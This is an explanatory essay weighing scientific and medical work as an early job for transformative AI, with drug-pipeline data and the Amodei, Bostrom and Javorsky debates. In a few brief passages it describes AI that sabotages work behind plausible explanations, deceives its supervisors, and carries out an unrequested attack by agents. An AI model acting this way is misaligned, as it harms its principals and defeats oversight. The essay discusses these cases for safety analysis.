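# Scientific and Medical Acceleration as an Early Job for Transformative AI

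## What it means to give early transformative AI a scientific job

Some AI developers and researchers propose that the first very powerful AI systems should work on science and medicine, for example by finding the causes of diseases, designing drugs and discovering new materials. They hope AI could do in a few years what would take human researchers decades. Dario Amodei, CEO of the AI company Anthropic, forecasts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. Others doubt that progress will be this fast, or accept the forecast but think AI should do some other job first.

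Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. A chatbot that helps a chemist write up her results does not qualify, but AI systems that did most of the thinking in the world's chemistry laboratories, so that new drugs and plastics arrived several times as fast, probably would.

People do not usually ask what a new general-purpose technology should do first. Nobody drew up an official order of uses for electricity, for example. Advanced AI might differ because the first very capable systems may be hard to trust, and there may be few of them. Running them could take so much specialised hardware that whoever controls them has to decide which work gets it.

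Trust here depends on alignment. An AI system is aligned if it reliably does what its principals (the people or organisations it works for) intend, including when they cannot check its work. Suppose a company asks an AI system which of a thousand molecules are likely to damage the liver. An aligned system gives its honest best estimate for all thousand, even if the company can afford to test only ten. Sabotage is deliberately bad or harmful work that an AI system makes look sound. A system with a conflicting aim could sabotage the same task by ranking the best molecule six-hundredth and attaching a fluent but wrong explanation. An honest mistake might look much the same from outside, which is a large part of why trust is difficult.

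If the first systems are imperfectly aligned, the choice of job matters for safety as well as benefit, because jobs differ in how easily people can check the work and how much damage bad work does before anyone notices.

### Who decides what comes first

What AI does early on also shapes the world that later, more capable systems enter. Forethought, a small research nonprofit, argues in *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) that early changes affect who holds power, how people think about AI and what tools they have when the harder problems come. The essay lists eighteen candidates for AI's first big effect, including faster medical research, mass unemployment, advanced robots and the automation of AI research itself.

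The essay describes some contrasting paths. In one, which Forethought calls the silent intelligence explosion, AI has modest effects, including on medicine, until a breakthrough lets AI systems improve AI very quickly. The world then meets extremely advanced systems with its institutions much as they are today. In another, the "turbocharged economy", AI drives growth in many sectors, research of all kinds speeds up but still needs people, and society learns by trial and error to handle AI systems of roughly human ability. In a third, AI first changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. Forethought would generally like to see the changes in this third path early, so the essay only partly supports putting medicine first.

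It also describes the order as something that "might be pretty malleable". Funders could fund some technologies before others or help people adopt some uses sooner, which Forethought calls differential speedup. This assumes a period when AI is strong enough to change a lot but not so strong that the order no longer matters. Forethought expects such a period mainly because technology rarely advances in large jumps. That is a sensible starting point, but it will not persuade someone who thinks that AI research done by AI is the exception.

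It may be that no one deliberately chooses which jobs early transformative AI does first, in which case the order would presumably depend on what customers will pay for. Forethought names investment and incentives among the factors to consider, though it does not claim that markets will set the order. If they do, medicine might do quite well. Businesses spent $116 billion on pharmaceutical research and development in 2022, according to *How Changes to Funding for the NIH* (2025), a Congressional Budget Office letter about the National Institutes of Health, the government body that funds much of American medical research. About $40 billion of that went to research before human trials, much of which consists of reading, designing and predicting. An industry that spends this much has good reason to buy AI without encouragement. It has less reason to buy AI for diseases whose patients cannot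 pay, so a deliberate choice could make more difference there.

How soon this question becomes practical depends on how good AI systems are at research. In December 2025 Forethought gave its opinion that the systems of the day "seem close to the kinds that could power important transformations", and AI systems have become considerably more capable since. A system can make a laboratory much faster even if people still pick the problems, run the equipment and catch the errors, as on Forethought's turbocharged path. Most of the early benefit to medicine could come from systems of that kind.

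### How a medicine reaches patients

Work on a new medicine usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body (most often a protein) whose behaviour contributes to a disease. Statins, for instance, block an enzyme that the liver uses to make cholesterol. Researchers screen large collections of compounds for ones that act on the target, then repeatedly alter the few that show some effect until one acts strongly enough, lasts long enough in the body and looks safe enough to pursue. They test this candidate molecule in cells and animals to estimate a dose and identify toxic effects.

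Before testing the candidate in people, the company developing it must apply to the regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The application includes the animal results, the trial plans and information on how the company makes the drug. The FDA has 30 days to respond. It can block the trials but rarely does.

The trials themselves come in three stages, which the FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, describes roughly as follows.

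- Phase I gives the drug to between 20 and 100 people, often healthy volunteers, over several months. Researchers look for the dose that the body tolerates.
- Phase II takes up to several hundred patients and lasts from several months to two years. It yields more safety data and early signs of effect, but it is too small to show whether the drug works.
- Phase III takes 300 to 3,000 patients and one to four years. It is there to establish whether the drug helps, and it has a better chance of picking up rare or slow side effects.

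The company then files for approval, normally with adequate data from two large controlled trials, and the regulator reviews the evidence on safety and efficacy. Manufacturing develops alongside the trials. Phase I requires doses, and by approval the company needs a process that makes the same product consistently at commercial scale. Developing that process may be routine for a small chemical, but it can be a substantial project of its own for a biologic, a drug derived from living cells. Studies continue after approval, sometimes in several thousand more patients.

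*Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimated averages for each stage of drug development from 2000 to 2018, using data on thousands of trial contracts for the costs.

| Stage | Months until the next stage starts | Share of candidates that go on | Direct cost, millions of 2018 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before human trials | 31.2 | 68.0% | 11.8 |
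| Phase I | 16.6 | 60.2% | 7.1 |
| Phase II | 27.2 | 35.9% | 21.0 |
| Phase III | 25.9 | 65.5% | 89.3 |
| FDA review | 16.2 | 88.3% | 2.6 |

**Time.** In the study by Sertkaya and colleagues, a drug takes a little over seven years to go from the start of Phase I to approval, or almost ten years including the work before trials. The Congressional Budget Office also uses seven years, but it takes the figure from this study, so it isn't independent confirmation. BIO, the biotechnology industry's trade association, gives 10.5 years from Phase I to approval. Part of the gap may come from how overlapping stages are counted. Companies often start Phase II while Phase I is still running, and adding up the full length of every stage in the Sertkaya study gives 9.7 years from Phase I. Much of the academic work on why a disease happens comes even earlier and isn't included in any of these totals.

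About one drug in ten that enters human trials wins approval, though the figure depends on the period and on what one counts. Multiplying the rates in the table from Phase I onwards gives 12.5 percent, close to the 12 percent in the Congressional Budget Office's *Research and Development in the Pharmaceutical Industry*. Sertkaya and colleagues' headline figure of 8.5 percent is lower because it starts before human trials. More recent industry figures are also lower. BIO gives 7.9 percent for 2011 to 2020, and *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, from Norstella, a firm that sells such data, gives 6.7 percent for 2014 to 2023, the lowest it has recorded. Norstella's figure is based on 10,954 pairings of a drug with a disease, according to In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*. A drug tried against three cancers and approved for one therefore counts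 as three attempts and one success, which probably makes the rate lower than it would be if each drug were counted once.

The sources mostly agree that drug candidates are least likely to pass Phase II, where the pass rate is 36 percent in the table and 28 percent in Norstella's data. The exception is the FDA's guide, which puts the share of drugs that move on from Phase III at 25 to 30 percent, compared with 55 percent for Norstella and 65.5 percent for Sertkaya and colleagues. The other figures deserve more weight because the guide gives no method.

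Not all of these failures are scientific. Norstella attributes the decline partly to harder diseases and partly to crowding, because companies drop drugs that look unlikely to be the first or the best of their kind. It also points to biological markers that show earlier when a drug is not having the desired effect, so companies stop before spending money on a large trial. An AI system that better predicted which molecules work would help with the scientific failures but do little for a sound drug that a company drops because three rivals are ahead of it.

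Sertkaya and colleagues estimate that the direct cost of one approved drug, including studies after approval, averages $172.7 million. That is much less than the figures usually cited in arguments over drug prices, because it leaves out the drugs that fail. For example, the stage before human trials costs $11.8 million per candidate, but only 8.5 percent of candidates at that stage reach the market, so a company pays for nearly twelve candidates per approved drug, or about $139 million. Accounting for failures at every stage raises the total to $515.8 million. Adding the return that investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited, at 11 percent a year after inflation, raises it to $879.3 million, with a 95 percent interval from $417 million to $1.3 billion.

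The work before trials accounts for 7 percent of direct spending, 27 percent with failures included, and 40 percent with the cost of waiting included too. Its importance therefore depends heavily on the measure, and people can easily pick the one that suits their argument about what AI could save.

Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*, used the research spending reported by 268 listed companies to estimate what firms spend for each month a patient is in a trial, then applied the result to 38 drugs that the FDA approved in 2019. Including failures and capital costs, the median drug cost $708 million and the mean drug $1.31 billion. Excluding just two drugs lowered the mean to $950 million, so the median is the better guide to a typical case. Costs also vary by type of disease. Sertkaya and colleagues estimated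 an average of $379 million for drugs against infections and almost $1.8 billion for drugs for pain and anaesthesia.

Whether drug development is getting less productive is disputed. A review article, *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, repeats a well-known calculation that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, has fallen about 80-fold since 1950. The Congressional Budget Office gives a more favorable account of recent years. The FDA approved an average of 38 new drugs a year from 2010 to 2019, 60 percent more than in the previous decade, and approvals began to rise around 2012 although spending had been flat since 2008.

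Changes early in this process reach patients slowly. In a 2025 letter, the Congressional Budget Office estimated the effects of a permanent 10 percent cut in NIH funding for outside preclinical research. The number of candidates entering Phase I would fall by 4.5 percent, with the full drop taking twelve years. The country would lose about 1 new drug in the first decade, 9 in the second and 20 in the third. The estimate covers funding for human researchers, and the office declined to extend it even to cuts of 35 to 38 percent, so it is not a forecast of AI's effects. But extra candidates would also have to go through trials, so their benefits would be delayed too. If an AI system produced a thousand excellent molecules tomorrow and nothing else changed, the first approvals would typically be about seven years away.

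### How a new material reaches use

A battery electrode or an aircraft alloy goes through similar stages with fewer formal checkpoints. A researcher or a computer model proposes a composition. A laboratory makes a few grams and measures the properties that matter, such as strength, conductivity or resistance to heat. Engineers then try to make it by the kilogram and later by the tonne, and a prospective customer builds it into a product and tests whether it lasts. Paying for a factory makes sense only after these tests.

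No agency approves most materials the way the FDA approves drugs, although aviation authorities certify what goes into aircraft and many countries regulate new chemicals. Customers do most of the checking. Testing needs no volunteers, so engineers can run hundreds of samples at once and can often heat or overload them to imitate years of wear in weeks. But manufacturing tends to be a bigger obstacle than it is for drugs. Patients take most drugs in milligrams, and buyers will pay a great deal per gram, while an electrode material has to be cheap by the tonne and survive the impurities of an industrial furnace. A compound that performs very well in a laboratory cell may never meet those requirements. Companies do not have to register materials projects as they do many drug trials, so success rates like those for medicines are much harder to find.

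## The case for putting medicine and science first

People who want early AI systems to work on medicine mostly rely on two arguments. One is that biology would move much faster with many more excellent researchers, and that AI could supply them. The other is that about 60 million people die each year, so the sooner medicine improves, the more lives it can save.

Dario Amodei made the best-known version of the first argument in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The essay also discusses mental health, poverty, government and work, but it starts with biology because Amodei thinks scientific progress there probably has the most potential to improve people's lives directly. He also thinks medicine has a practical advantage because doctors and patients generally use a new drug once it exists, whereas regulation and misplaced fear have limited the use of nuclear power and supersonic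 flight. He does not say that AI companies should hold back other uses until cures exist.

### How much intelligence can speed up biology

Amodei's forecast starts from the day powerful AI exists. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work alone on tasks that take weeks. Its developer can run millions of copies, each thinking 10 to 100 times as fast as a human. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

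Amodei rejects both the idea that such a country would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little because science is always waiting for data or permission. To estimate its effect, he uses the economic concept of marginal returns. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots, so the marginal return to pilots is low. He applies this to intelligence by asking how much faster a task goes when more or better thinking is added and everything else stays the same, and he names five things that limit the speedup.

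- The outside world has its own speed. Cells take days to grow, and scientists often have to run experiments in sequence because each one builds on the last.
- The data may not exist. Particle physicists have many theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict, and even an enormously better computer could see only slightly further ahead.
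- People set limits through laws, habits and government decisions.
- Physical laws set limits too, for instance on how many transistors fit on a chip.

He thinks the main obstacles in biology are slow experiments, poor data and complexity, and that human rules matter later, in clinical trials. He expects these obstacles to hold AI back at first, then weaken as AI finds ways around them, for example by developing a cell test that replaces an animal experiment.

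Amodei argues that powerful AI would be a "virtual biologist" that does the whole job. It would choose the question, design the experiment, tell a laboratory robot or a human technician how to run it, and invent a new way of measuring if existing ones were inadequate. This is his reply to the many biologists who are sceptical because they think of AI as a way to analyse data, and better analysis cannot make up for bad data. If a laboratory wanted to know why some tumours resist a drug, for example, an analysis tool would search for patterns in its existing samples. A virtual biologist might notice that those samples mix resistant cells with ordinary ones, and ask a technician to separate them and start again.

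### Ten times as many discoveries

Amodei thinks that a few discoveries, perhaps one major one a year, arguably drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are ways to measure living things or change them precisely. His examples include the gene-editing method CRISPR, genome sequencing, new kinds of microscope, mRNA vaccines, and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors take out a patient's immune cells and reprogram them to attack cancer. He thinks such discoveries could happen at least ten times as often if there were many more talented, creative researchers.

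He gives three reasons. A tiny number of researchers make most of these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or the number of experiments. Many discoveries could also have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it. Finally, the successful projects were often small and improvised, and few people expected much of them, so a lack of money probably did not hold discoveries back.

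These arguments are reasonable, but all three patterns have other possible explanations. A scientist who has made one great discovery gets more funding and better students, which makes a second one easier. An idea that looks obvious 25 years later may have needed tools that nobody had at the time. People remember the small projects that succeeded and forget the ones that failed, so it is hard to know how often such projects work.

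Amodei adds that most of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so AI systems could pursue many at once. He also points to AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes far better than decades of careful physics modelling did, though he accepts that it is a narrow tool in a narrow field.

If biologists made ten major discoveries a year instead of one, they would make the next 50 to 100 years' worth in 5 to 10 years. Amodei calls this forecast the compressed 21st century.

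The step from faster discoveries to faster progress overall is weaker. If major discoveries drove half of progress and the other half continued at today's speed, biology would move 5.5 times as fast, and ten years would bring 55 years of progress instead of 100. Amodei gets the full tenfold speedup by assuming that everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from the major discoveries. That may be true, but he gives no separate evidence for it.

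Amodei is also very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year. Some discoveries need earlier ones, and researchers have to repeat many experiments before they get them right. An experiment that needs eight rounds of three months each takes two years, however clever the researchers are. A million copies of an AI system could work on other projects during that time but could not do much to shorten that one. That is why he can doubt a century of progress in one year and still be open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, an idea he admits may sound absurd. He allows about a year for all the trials of a drug that works very well.

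Amodei's list of what the compressed century might contain includes prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases, a reduction of 95 percent or more in cancer deaths, prevention of Alzheimer's disease and a human lifespan of about 150 years. He says he had no rigorous method for compiling it. Some of the items extend past trends, but those trends do not always reach his figures. Cancer death rates, for instance, have been falling by about 2 percent a year. At that rate they would fall by 64 percent in 50 years and 87 percent in 100, so a 95 percent cut within a century would require a faster decline. The lifespan figure continues the rise in life expectancy from about 40 to 75 during the 20th century. Much of that rise came from preventing childhood deaths, as Amodei acknowledges, and that gain cannot be repeated.

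### Hassabis, Altman and the Institute for Progress

Other AI leaders have made similar forecasts with less argument behind them. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, told the American television programme *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that the end of disease might be within reach in about a decade. Sam Altman, CEO of OpenAI, said at the White House in January 2025 that AI would help cure diseases at an unprecedented rate. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that both men supported Amodei's call to slow AI development in September 2026. This does not mean they have revised their medical forecasts, since someone can expect enormous benefits from a technology and still want to build it more slowly.

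The Institute for Progress, an American think tank that promotes faster scientific progress, has written about whether AI systems can do research at all. Its 2026 essay *Should we pace AI self-improvement?*, published on Noahpinion, describes a test in which Anthropic had its models propose and test their own hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97 percent, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time, five to seven days, improved it by 23 percent.

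This is some evidence that AI could do the thinking part of a virtual biologist's job. It is weaker evidence for the lab work, because the experiments were on software and gave results quickly, while a biologist with an equally good hypothesis might have to wait months for results from mice. The institute also describes the evidence on research taste, the ability to pick promising questions, as less clear than the evidence on other skills, and Amodei's argument about discoveries depends most on taste.

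### Whether AI would stop at the level of top humans

A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, made a different objection to the 2024 essay. Amodei seems to assume that for 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives, the world will have a million or so systems somewhat smarter than the smartest people and perhaps 100 times as fast. The commenter saw no argument for why AI would stop there rather than become radically smarter, faster and more numerous. The commenter thought Amodei should say so if he expected people to slow AI down deliberately.

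Amodei had addressed part of this in one of the essay's notes, writing that powerful AI would probably help build even more powerful AI, but that this effect would be smaller than people might imagine. Each further gain in intelligence would help less, because cells, data and people would limit the pace of progress.

Diminishing returns in biology are a decent answer to the objection when it concerns how quickly cures arrive, since even a system a thousand times smarter than a Nobel laureate might still have to wait for mouse experiments to finish. They are a much worse answer to doubts about whether anyone could trust or control such a system. An AI system does not need to run slow experiments to deceive its supervisors or break into a computer network, so diminishing returns in biology would not limit those dangers much. The objection therefore casts more doubt on the prospect of a calm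 decade of medical progress than on the number of cures in it.

### The cost of waiting

The second argument for putting medicine first is that people die while waiting for cures. The journalist Kelsey Piper made an early version of it in a 2023 essay, *The costs of caution*. She argued that if AI could do a century of medical research in a few years, slowing AI down would lead to deaths that earlier cures would have prevented, and that people who want to slow it down should take those deaths into account.

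Strictly, this argument is about how soon to build powerful AI, but it also affects which job to give it. If saving lives is the reason for accepting the risk, the systems should presumably do work that saves lives.

Suppose that AI-driven medicine would eventually prevent 30 million deaths a year, about half of the current total, and that a one-year delay in AI would put all of this back by a year. The delay would then lead to 30 million additional deaths. Suppose also that powerful AI has some chance of killing all 8.2 billion people alive, and that safety researchers would use the extra year to reduce that chance. Since 30 million is 0.37 percent of 8.2 billion, the delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it cut the risk by more than 0.37 percentage points, for example from 5 percent to 4.6 percent.

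A one-year delay would lose 30 million lives in total even if the cures came gradually and saved fewer people than that in the first year. The delay moves the whole rise in lives saved back by a year, so once the rise is complete, the total loss is the same however long it took.

Other assumptions make more difference. The table changes one at a time.

| Assumption | Cut in risk needed to justify the delay, in percentage points |
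|---|---|
| One-year delay, 30 million lives a year | 0.37 |
| Two-year delay | 0.73 |
| AI medicine prevents 10 million deaths a year | 0.12 |
| Half of the benefit arrives on time anyway | 0.18 |
| Counting years of life: 15 for each death prevented, 40 for each person killed by AI | 0.14 |
| Counting 100 billion future people as well | 0.03 |

The fourth row matters because existing models would remain available if the development of new ones slowed. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, says that today's models could still transform science and medicine if companies stopped building stronger ones tomorrow. If she is even partly right, the usual way of estimating the harm from a delay overstates it.

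The row on years of life makes waiting look better because most people who die in a given year are old, while an extinction would kill children too. This adjustment disappears if the new medicine would give a 75-year-old as many extra years as anyone else. The row on future people makes waiting look better still, because extinction would prevent all of their lives and a year's delay would prevent very few. But the calculation leaves out the pain and disability that earlier cures would spare people, and any risk that the delay itself creates, for example by letting a less careful developer get ahead. If the delay added 0.2 points of risk, the safety work would have to remove 0.57 points.

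Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose work made the idea of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) widely known, has developed a much more elaborate version of this argument. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, and compares it instead to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, in this case ordinary mortality. The writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares claim that if anyone builds such a system, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 445*).

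Bostrom takes a person-affecting stance, counting only the effects on people who already exist. His models include progress in safety, a discount on later benefits, improvements in quality of life, and a slightly lower value for each extra healthy year than for the one before. He finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. Giving extra weight to people who are worse off makes the best wait even shorter. For many of the values he tries, the best plan is to move quickly and then pause briefly near the end.

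A high risk could be acceptable to someone who stands to gain many years of life. Suppose a 40-year-old expects to live another 40 years, or another 110 if superintelligence goes well and people live to 150. If the choice is between building it now and never building it, building it now increases her life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing her is below about 64 percent. Hardly anyone faces that choice, though. If the alternative is building it next year, the benefit of not waiting depends on a person's chance of dying in the meantime. In a rich country that is roughly 5 percent for an 80-year-old and about 0.1 percent or less for a 20-year-old, so the two could reasonably disagree about whether to wait.

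Waiting also becomes less useful if safety research slows down. Suppose the first year of delay cuts the risk by 2 percentage points, the second by 1 and the third by 0.2. If a year of delay must cut the risk by at least 0.37 points to be worthwhile, the calculation favours waiting two years and then going ahead, even if the remaining risk is 10 percent. This is probably the hardest part of the argument to accept, and it depends on the claim that further waiting would achieve so little.

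*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also suggests that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity. Under the model, people who care mainly about their own survival should accept more. That is a reason to be careful about who does the calculation, since the leaders of AI companies may not weigh future generations as the public would.

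Bostrom does not claim to have settled the question. In the post introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had also planned to analyse timing from an impersonal point of view, with the aim of minimising existential risk, but left this out because the paper was already so long. In the comments, he adds that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct or that he endorses it overall. He also accepts that if weaker AI or ordinary research produced life-extending medicine first, the best date for superintelligence could be considerably later, perhaps by decades. This seems like one of the better reasons to put medicine early, because drugs that kept people alive longer would reduce the harm of waiting for safety research.

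Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematical statistician who writes about AI risk, regards Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

### Expecting cures while slowing down

Amodei has not withdrawn his forecast. In 2024 he wrote that the whole list might come true within 7 to 12 years, between 2031 and 2036, if powerful AI arrived soon. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) says that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, which is the same period. But he also calls on the industry to slow down.

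He gives two reasons. The first is that AI systems increasingly help build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He thinks this has made AI advance drastically faster since about the summer, though in a 2024 note he had expected its effect to be limited. The second is an incident in which a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. He worries that a more capable group with similar flaws could do catastrophic damage.

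Amodei reconciles the forecast with the slowdown mainly by keeping the slowdown short. He thinks "an extra year or two" of alignment work before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. Training would continue, but companies would take longer to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would check their work. On the figures above, a two-year delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by 0.73 percentage points to be worthwhile, say from 5 percent to about 4.3 percent. Anyone who thinks the risk is that large and that two years of work would reduce it substantially can accept the whole medical forecast and still want to wait.

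Amodei does not make this calculation, and he dislikes the thinking behind it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he says he went into AI in 2014 because he had come to see it as the most effective way to speed up biomedical research. He objects to treating AI as a roll of "cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the chance depends on how companies build the technology and how governments regulate it. His objection is a fair caution about the worked example, where the year of delay helps only if someone uses it well.

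He also says that a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. In a September interview with CNN, reported in NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?*, he said that going too slowly would put the wrong people in charge and make disaster more likely.

So far the actual delays are much shorter than a year. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, Anthropic has postponed training its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days after training each new model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making AI more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring such waits to last 60 to 90 days.

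The critics think this is far too little. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He thinks the driver needs to stop, and that Amodei is offering to slow to 85.

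The six-week postponement would be worthwhile even if it delayed every future cure by six weeks, provided it cut the risk of extinction by about 0.04 percentage points. That is a small reduction, but Häggström doubts that waits this short reduce the risk at all.

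## The case that ordinary AI tools are enough for medicine

Amodei, Bostrom and Piper disagree about how long to wait for powerful AI, but all three think waiting will lead to more deaths. Some critics think it will lead to far fewer than the three suppose, because today's kinds of AI could do most of what patients need if people aimed them at particular medical problems and gave them better data. If they are right, the hope of curing disease is no reason to build anything more powerful.

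Emilia Javorsky makes this argument at greatest length in *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (Javorsky, 2026). She is a physician who has run clinical trials and co-founded companies, and she works at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. When doctors diagnosed her father with oesophageal cancer, she found that the five-year survival rate was 20 percent, and fourteen years later it was 21.9 percent.

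She asks whether a lack of intelligence is what holds a problem up and, if so, whether current AI could already supply what is missing. For cancer, she thinks the main obstacles are not a lack of intelligence, and that existing tools can deal with most of the remaining ones.

### Why Javorsky thinks intelligence is not the bottleneck

Medical knowledge has grown far faster than the number of cures. Javorsky cites an estimate that the time it takes to double fell from 50 years in the 1950s to 73 days by 2020, and says that cancer deaths and drug approvals have stayed largely flat. If medicine mainly lacked intelligence, some of this growth in knowledge should have improved patients' survival. Javorsky also thinks the world has more brilliant scientists than it can equip with laboratories.

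Her numbers are weak. She repeated the 73-day figure in *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* (2026), a podcast episode from the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critical of the technology industry. The centre's published corrections trace it to a 2011 paper that gives no method, and its figure for 2020 could only have been a guess. Outcomes have not been flat either. A 2 percent annual fall in cancer death rates, the figure in the previous section, compounds to a third over 20 years, and the FDA approved 60 percent more new drugs a year in the 2010s than in the decade before.

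Javorsky could still fairly say that cures have lagged far behind knowledge. But Amodei's claim is about the few people who make major discoveries, and the number of published findings is poor evidence of whether more people like them would help.

Cancer is also a bad target for a single cure. It is more than 200 diseases, as a writer for the AI publication Transformer points out. Mutations differ between patients and between cells in the same tumour. Javorsky notes that *Hallmarks of Cancer*, a well-known series of papers on the traits tumours share, listed 6 in 2000 and at least 14 by 2022. Better measurement made the disease look more complicated. In IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Really Need Smarter AI to Cure Cancer?* (2026), she says the realistic hope is personalised treatment that makes cancer a condition people live with. She goes too far in saying that medicine has never cured a complex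 chronic disease, since the podcast's corrections list hepatitis C and some leukaemias as exceptions.

Complexity doesn't clearly favour her side, though. A disease with a thousand variants needs a thousand rounds of analysis and design, and many AI systems could share that work. They would have more trouble with testing, because each variant has fewer patients to recruit.

Javorsky's argument about data is stronger. A chess program can practise against itself because its programmers know all the rules, but nobody has a complete set of rules for the human body, so AI has to learn from measurements, which are poor. Javorsky says that hospitals designed their electronic records for billing, that up to 70 percent of biomedical findings fail when other researchers repeat the work, and that 97 percent of the treatments that cure mice fail in people. The United States has no national collection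 that links cancer patients' genes, scans and outcomes. The cancer researcher Trey Ideker told Fortune (2025) much the same, and wants as much investment in capturing and linking data as in computers.

She adds that simulating one person for a week would take the age of the universe, even on an Earth covered in computer chips. But predicting whether a drug will work doesn't require simulating every atom in a body.

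Finally, a drug that works may never reach patients if nobody can profit from it. Doctors keep new antibiotics in reserve so that bacteria do not become resistant, so even a good one sells badly. Javorsky's example is halicin, an antibiotic that researchers found with AI and validated in 2020 but that patients still cannot get. She blames the market. The market is bad, but an average drug takes 7 to 10.5 years to get from the start of Phase I to approval, in addition to the preclinical work, so halicin would probably not be on sale yet anyway.

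Javorsky thinks investors have misjudged the problem too. She compares a projected $540 billion of private spending on building superintelligence in 2026 with the $7.2 billion 2025 budget of the National Cancer Institute, which funds most basic cancer research in the United States. This sets a whole industry against one public agency and leaves out the drug companies. And if investors abandoned data centres, they might not pay for cancer databases instead, since by her own account markets are bad at funding things like that.

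### Her roadmap

Javorsky does not want less AI in medicine. *The Roadmap Forward*, which accompanies her essay, has three parts:

- Fund the specialised tools that already help. These include programs that predict whether a compound will be toxic, find new uses for old drugs, spot tumours in scans or make trials run faster.
- Do more of what already looks promising in cancer care, such as screening, vaccination against the viruses that cause some cancers, and trials that test several drugs at once. She also wants a national cancer data collection, and a version of CAR-T therapy that costs $10,000 to $20,000 instead of about $500,000.
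- Remove ten general obstacles to medical progress. Researchers lack good data on healthy people and rarely publish failed experiments, for instance, and companies often earn more from treating a disease for years than from curing it.

The obstacle she considers most important is the lack of early signs that a treatment is working. Doctors may have to follow cancer patients for five or six years to find out. A reliable surrogate endpoint, a marker that shows the result sooner, could cut years from a trial. But researchers would have to follow the disease through at least one full course in people to validate it.

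Hardly any of this plan requires superintelligence, but several items are unsolved research problems, including better substitutes for mice and cheaper ways to make cell therapies. A better scientist would presumably solve them sooner. Her reforms would also make more capable AI more useful, because the supply of good drugs would matter more if payment rules and regulators stopped holding them back.

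### Marcus and the need for better algorithms

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, agrees with most of Javorsky's essay. In *F Cancer*, he shares her dislike of the idea that the right algorithm would make cancer disappear. He repeats her example of tanespimycin, a drug in which further investment was difficult to justify because it was hard to make and close to the end of its patent.

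Marcus disagrees with Javorsky about how good the algorithms already are. He thinks she underestimates how important it is to find the right algorithm and how far away that is. He quotes David Ricks, the head of the drug company Eli Lilly, who says that general models are not particularly good at biology or chemistry because they train on human language. Marcus wants AI that reasons much better about chemistry, physics and biology. He expects the main benefit in the near term to come from giving researchers better tools, so his disagreement with Javorsky is mostly about what happens later.

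Marcus also cites an analysis in which 92 percent of drugs that work in animals prove toxic in people. BIO's figures imply that 92 percent of drugs entering human trials fail for all reasons combined, so the analysis probably included failures from causes other than toxicity.

### What AlphaFold did and left undone

Javorsky and Marcus can point to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's tool for predicting protein shapes. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what can attach to it. A drug designer wants to know whether the target protein has a pocket that a molecule could fit. Finding a protein's shape by experiment can take a doctoral student years. AlphaFold predicts it from the order of the amino acids, and in July 2021 DeepMind released predictions for nearly every protein in the human body.

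Predicting a protein's shape from its sequence suited AI unusually well. For decades, scientists had added the sequences and shapes they worked out to a shared database, the Protein Data Bank, which gave DeepMind plenty of clean training examples. Experimenters could check the predictions with methods they already trusted. The task did not require choosing a question, planning a project or deciding what to do when an experiment failed, so a narrow tool like AlphaFold was enough.

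Javorsky fairly credits AlphaFold's success as much to data as to AI. But other groups could use the same database and did not do nearly as well, which supports Marcus's point about algorithms.

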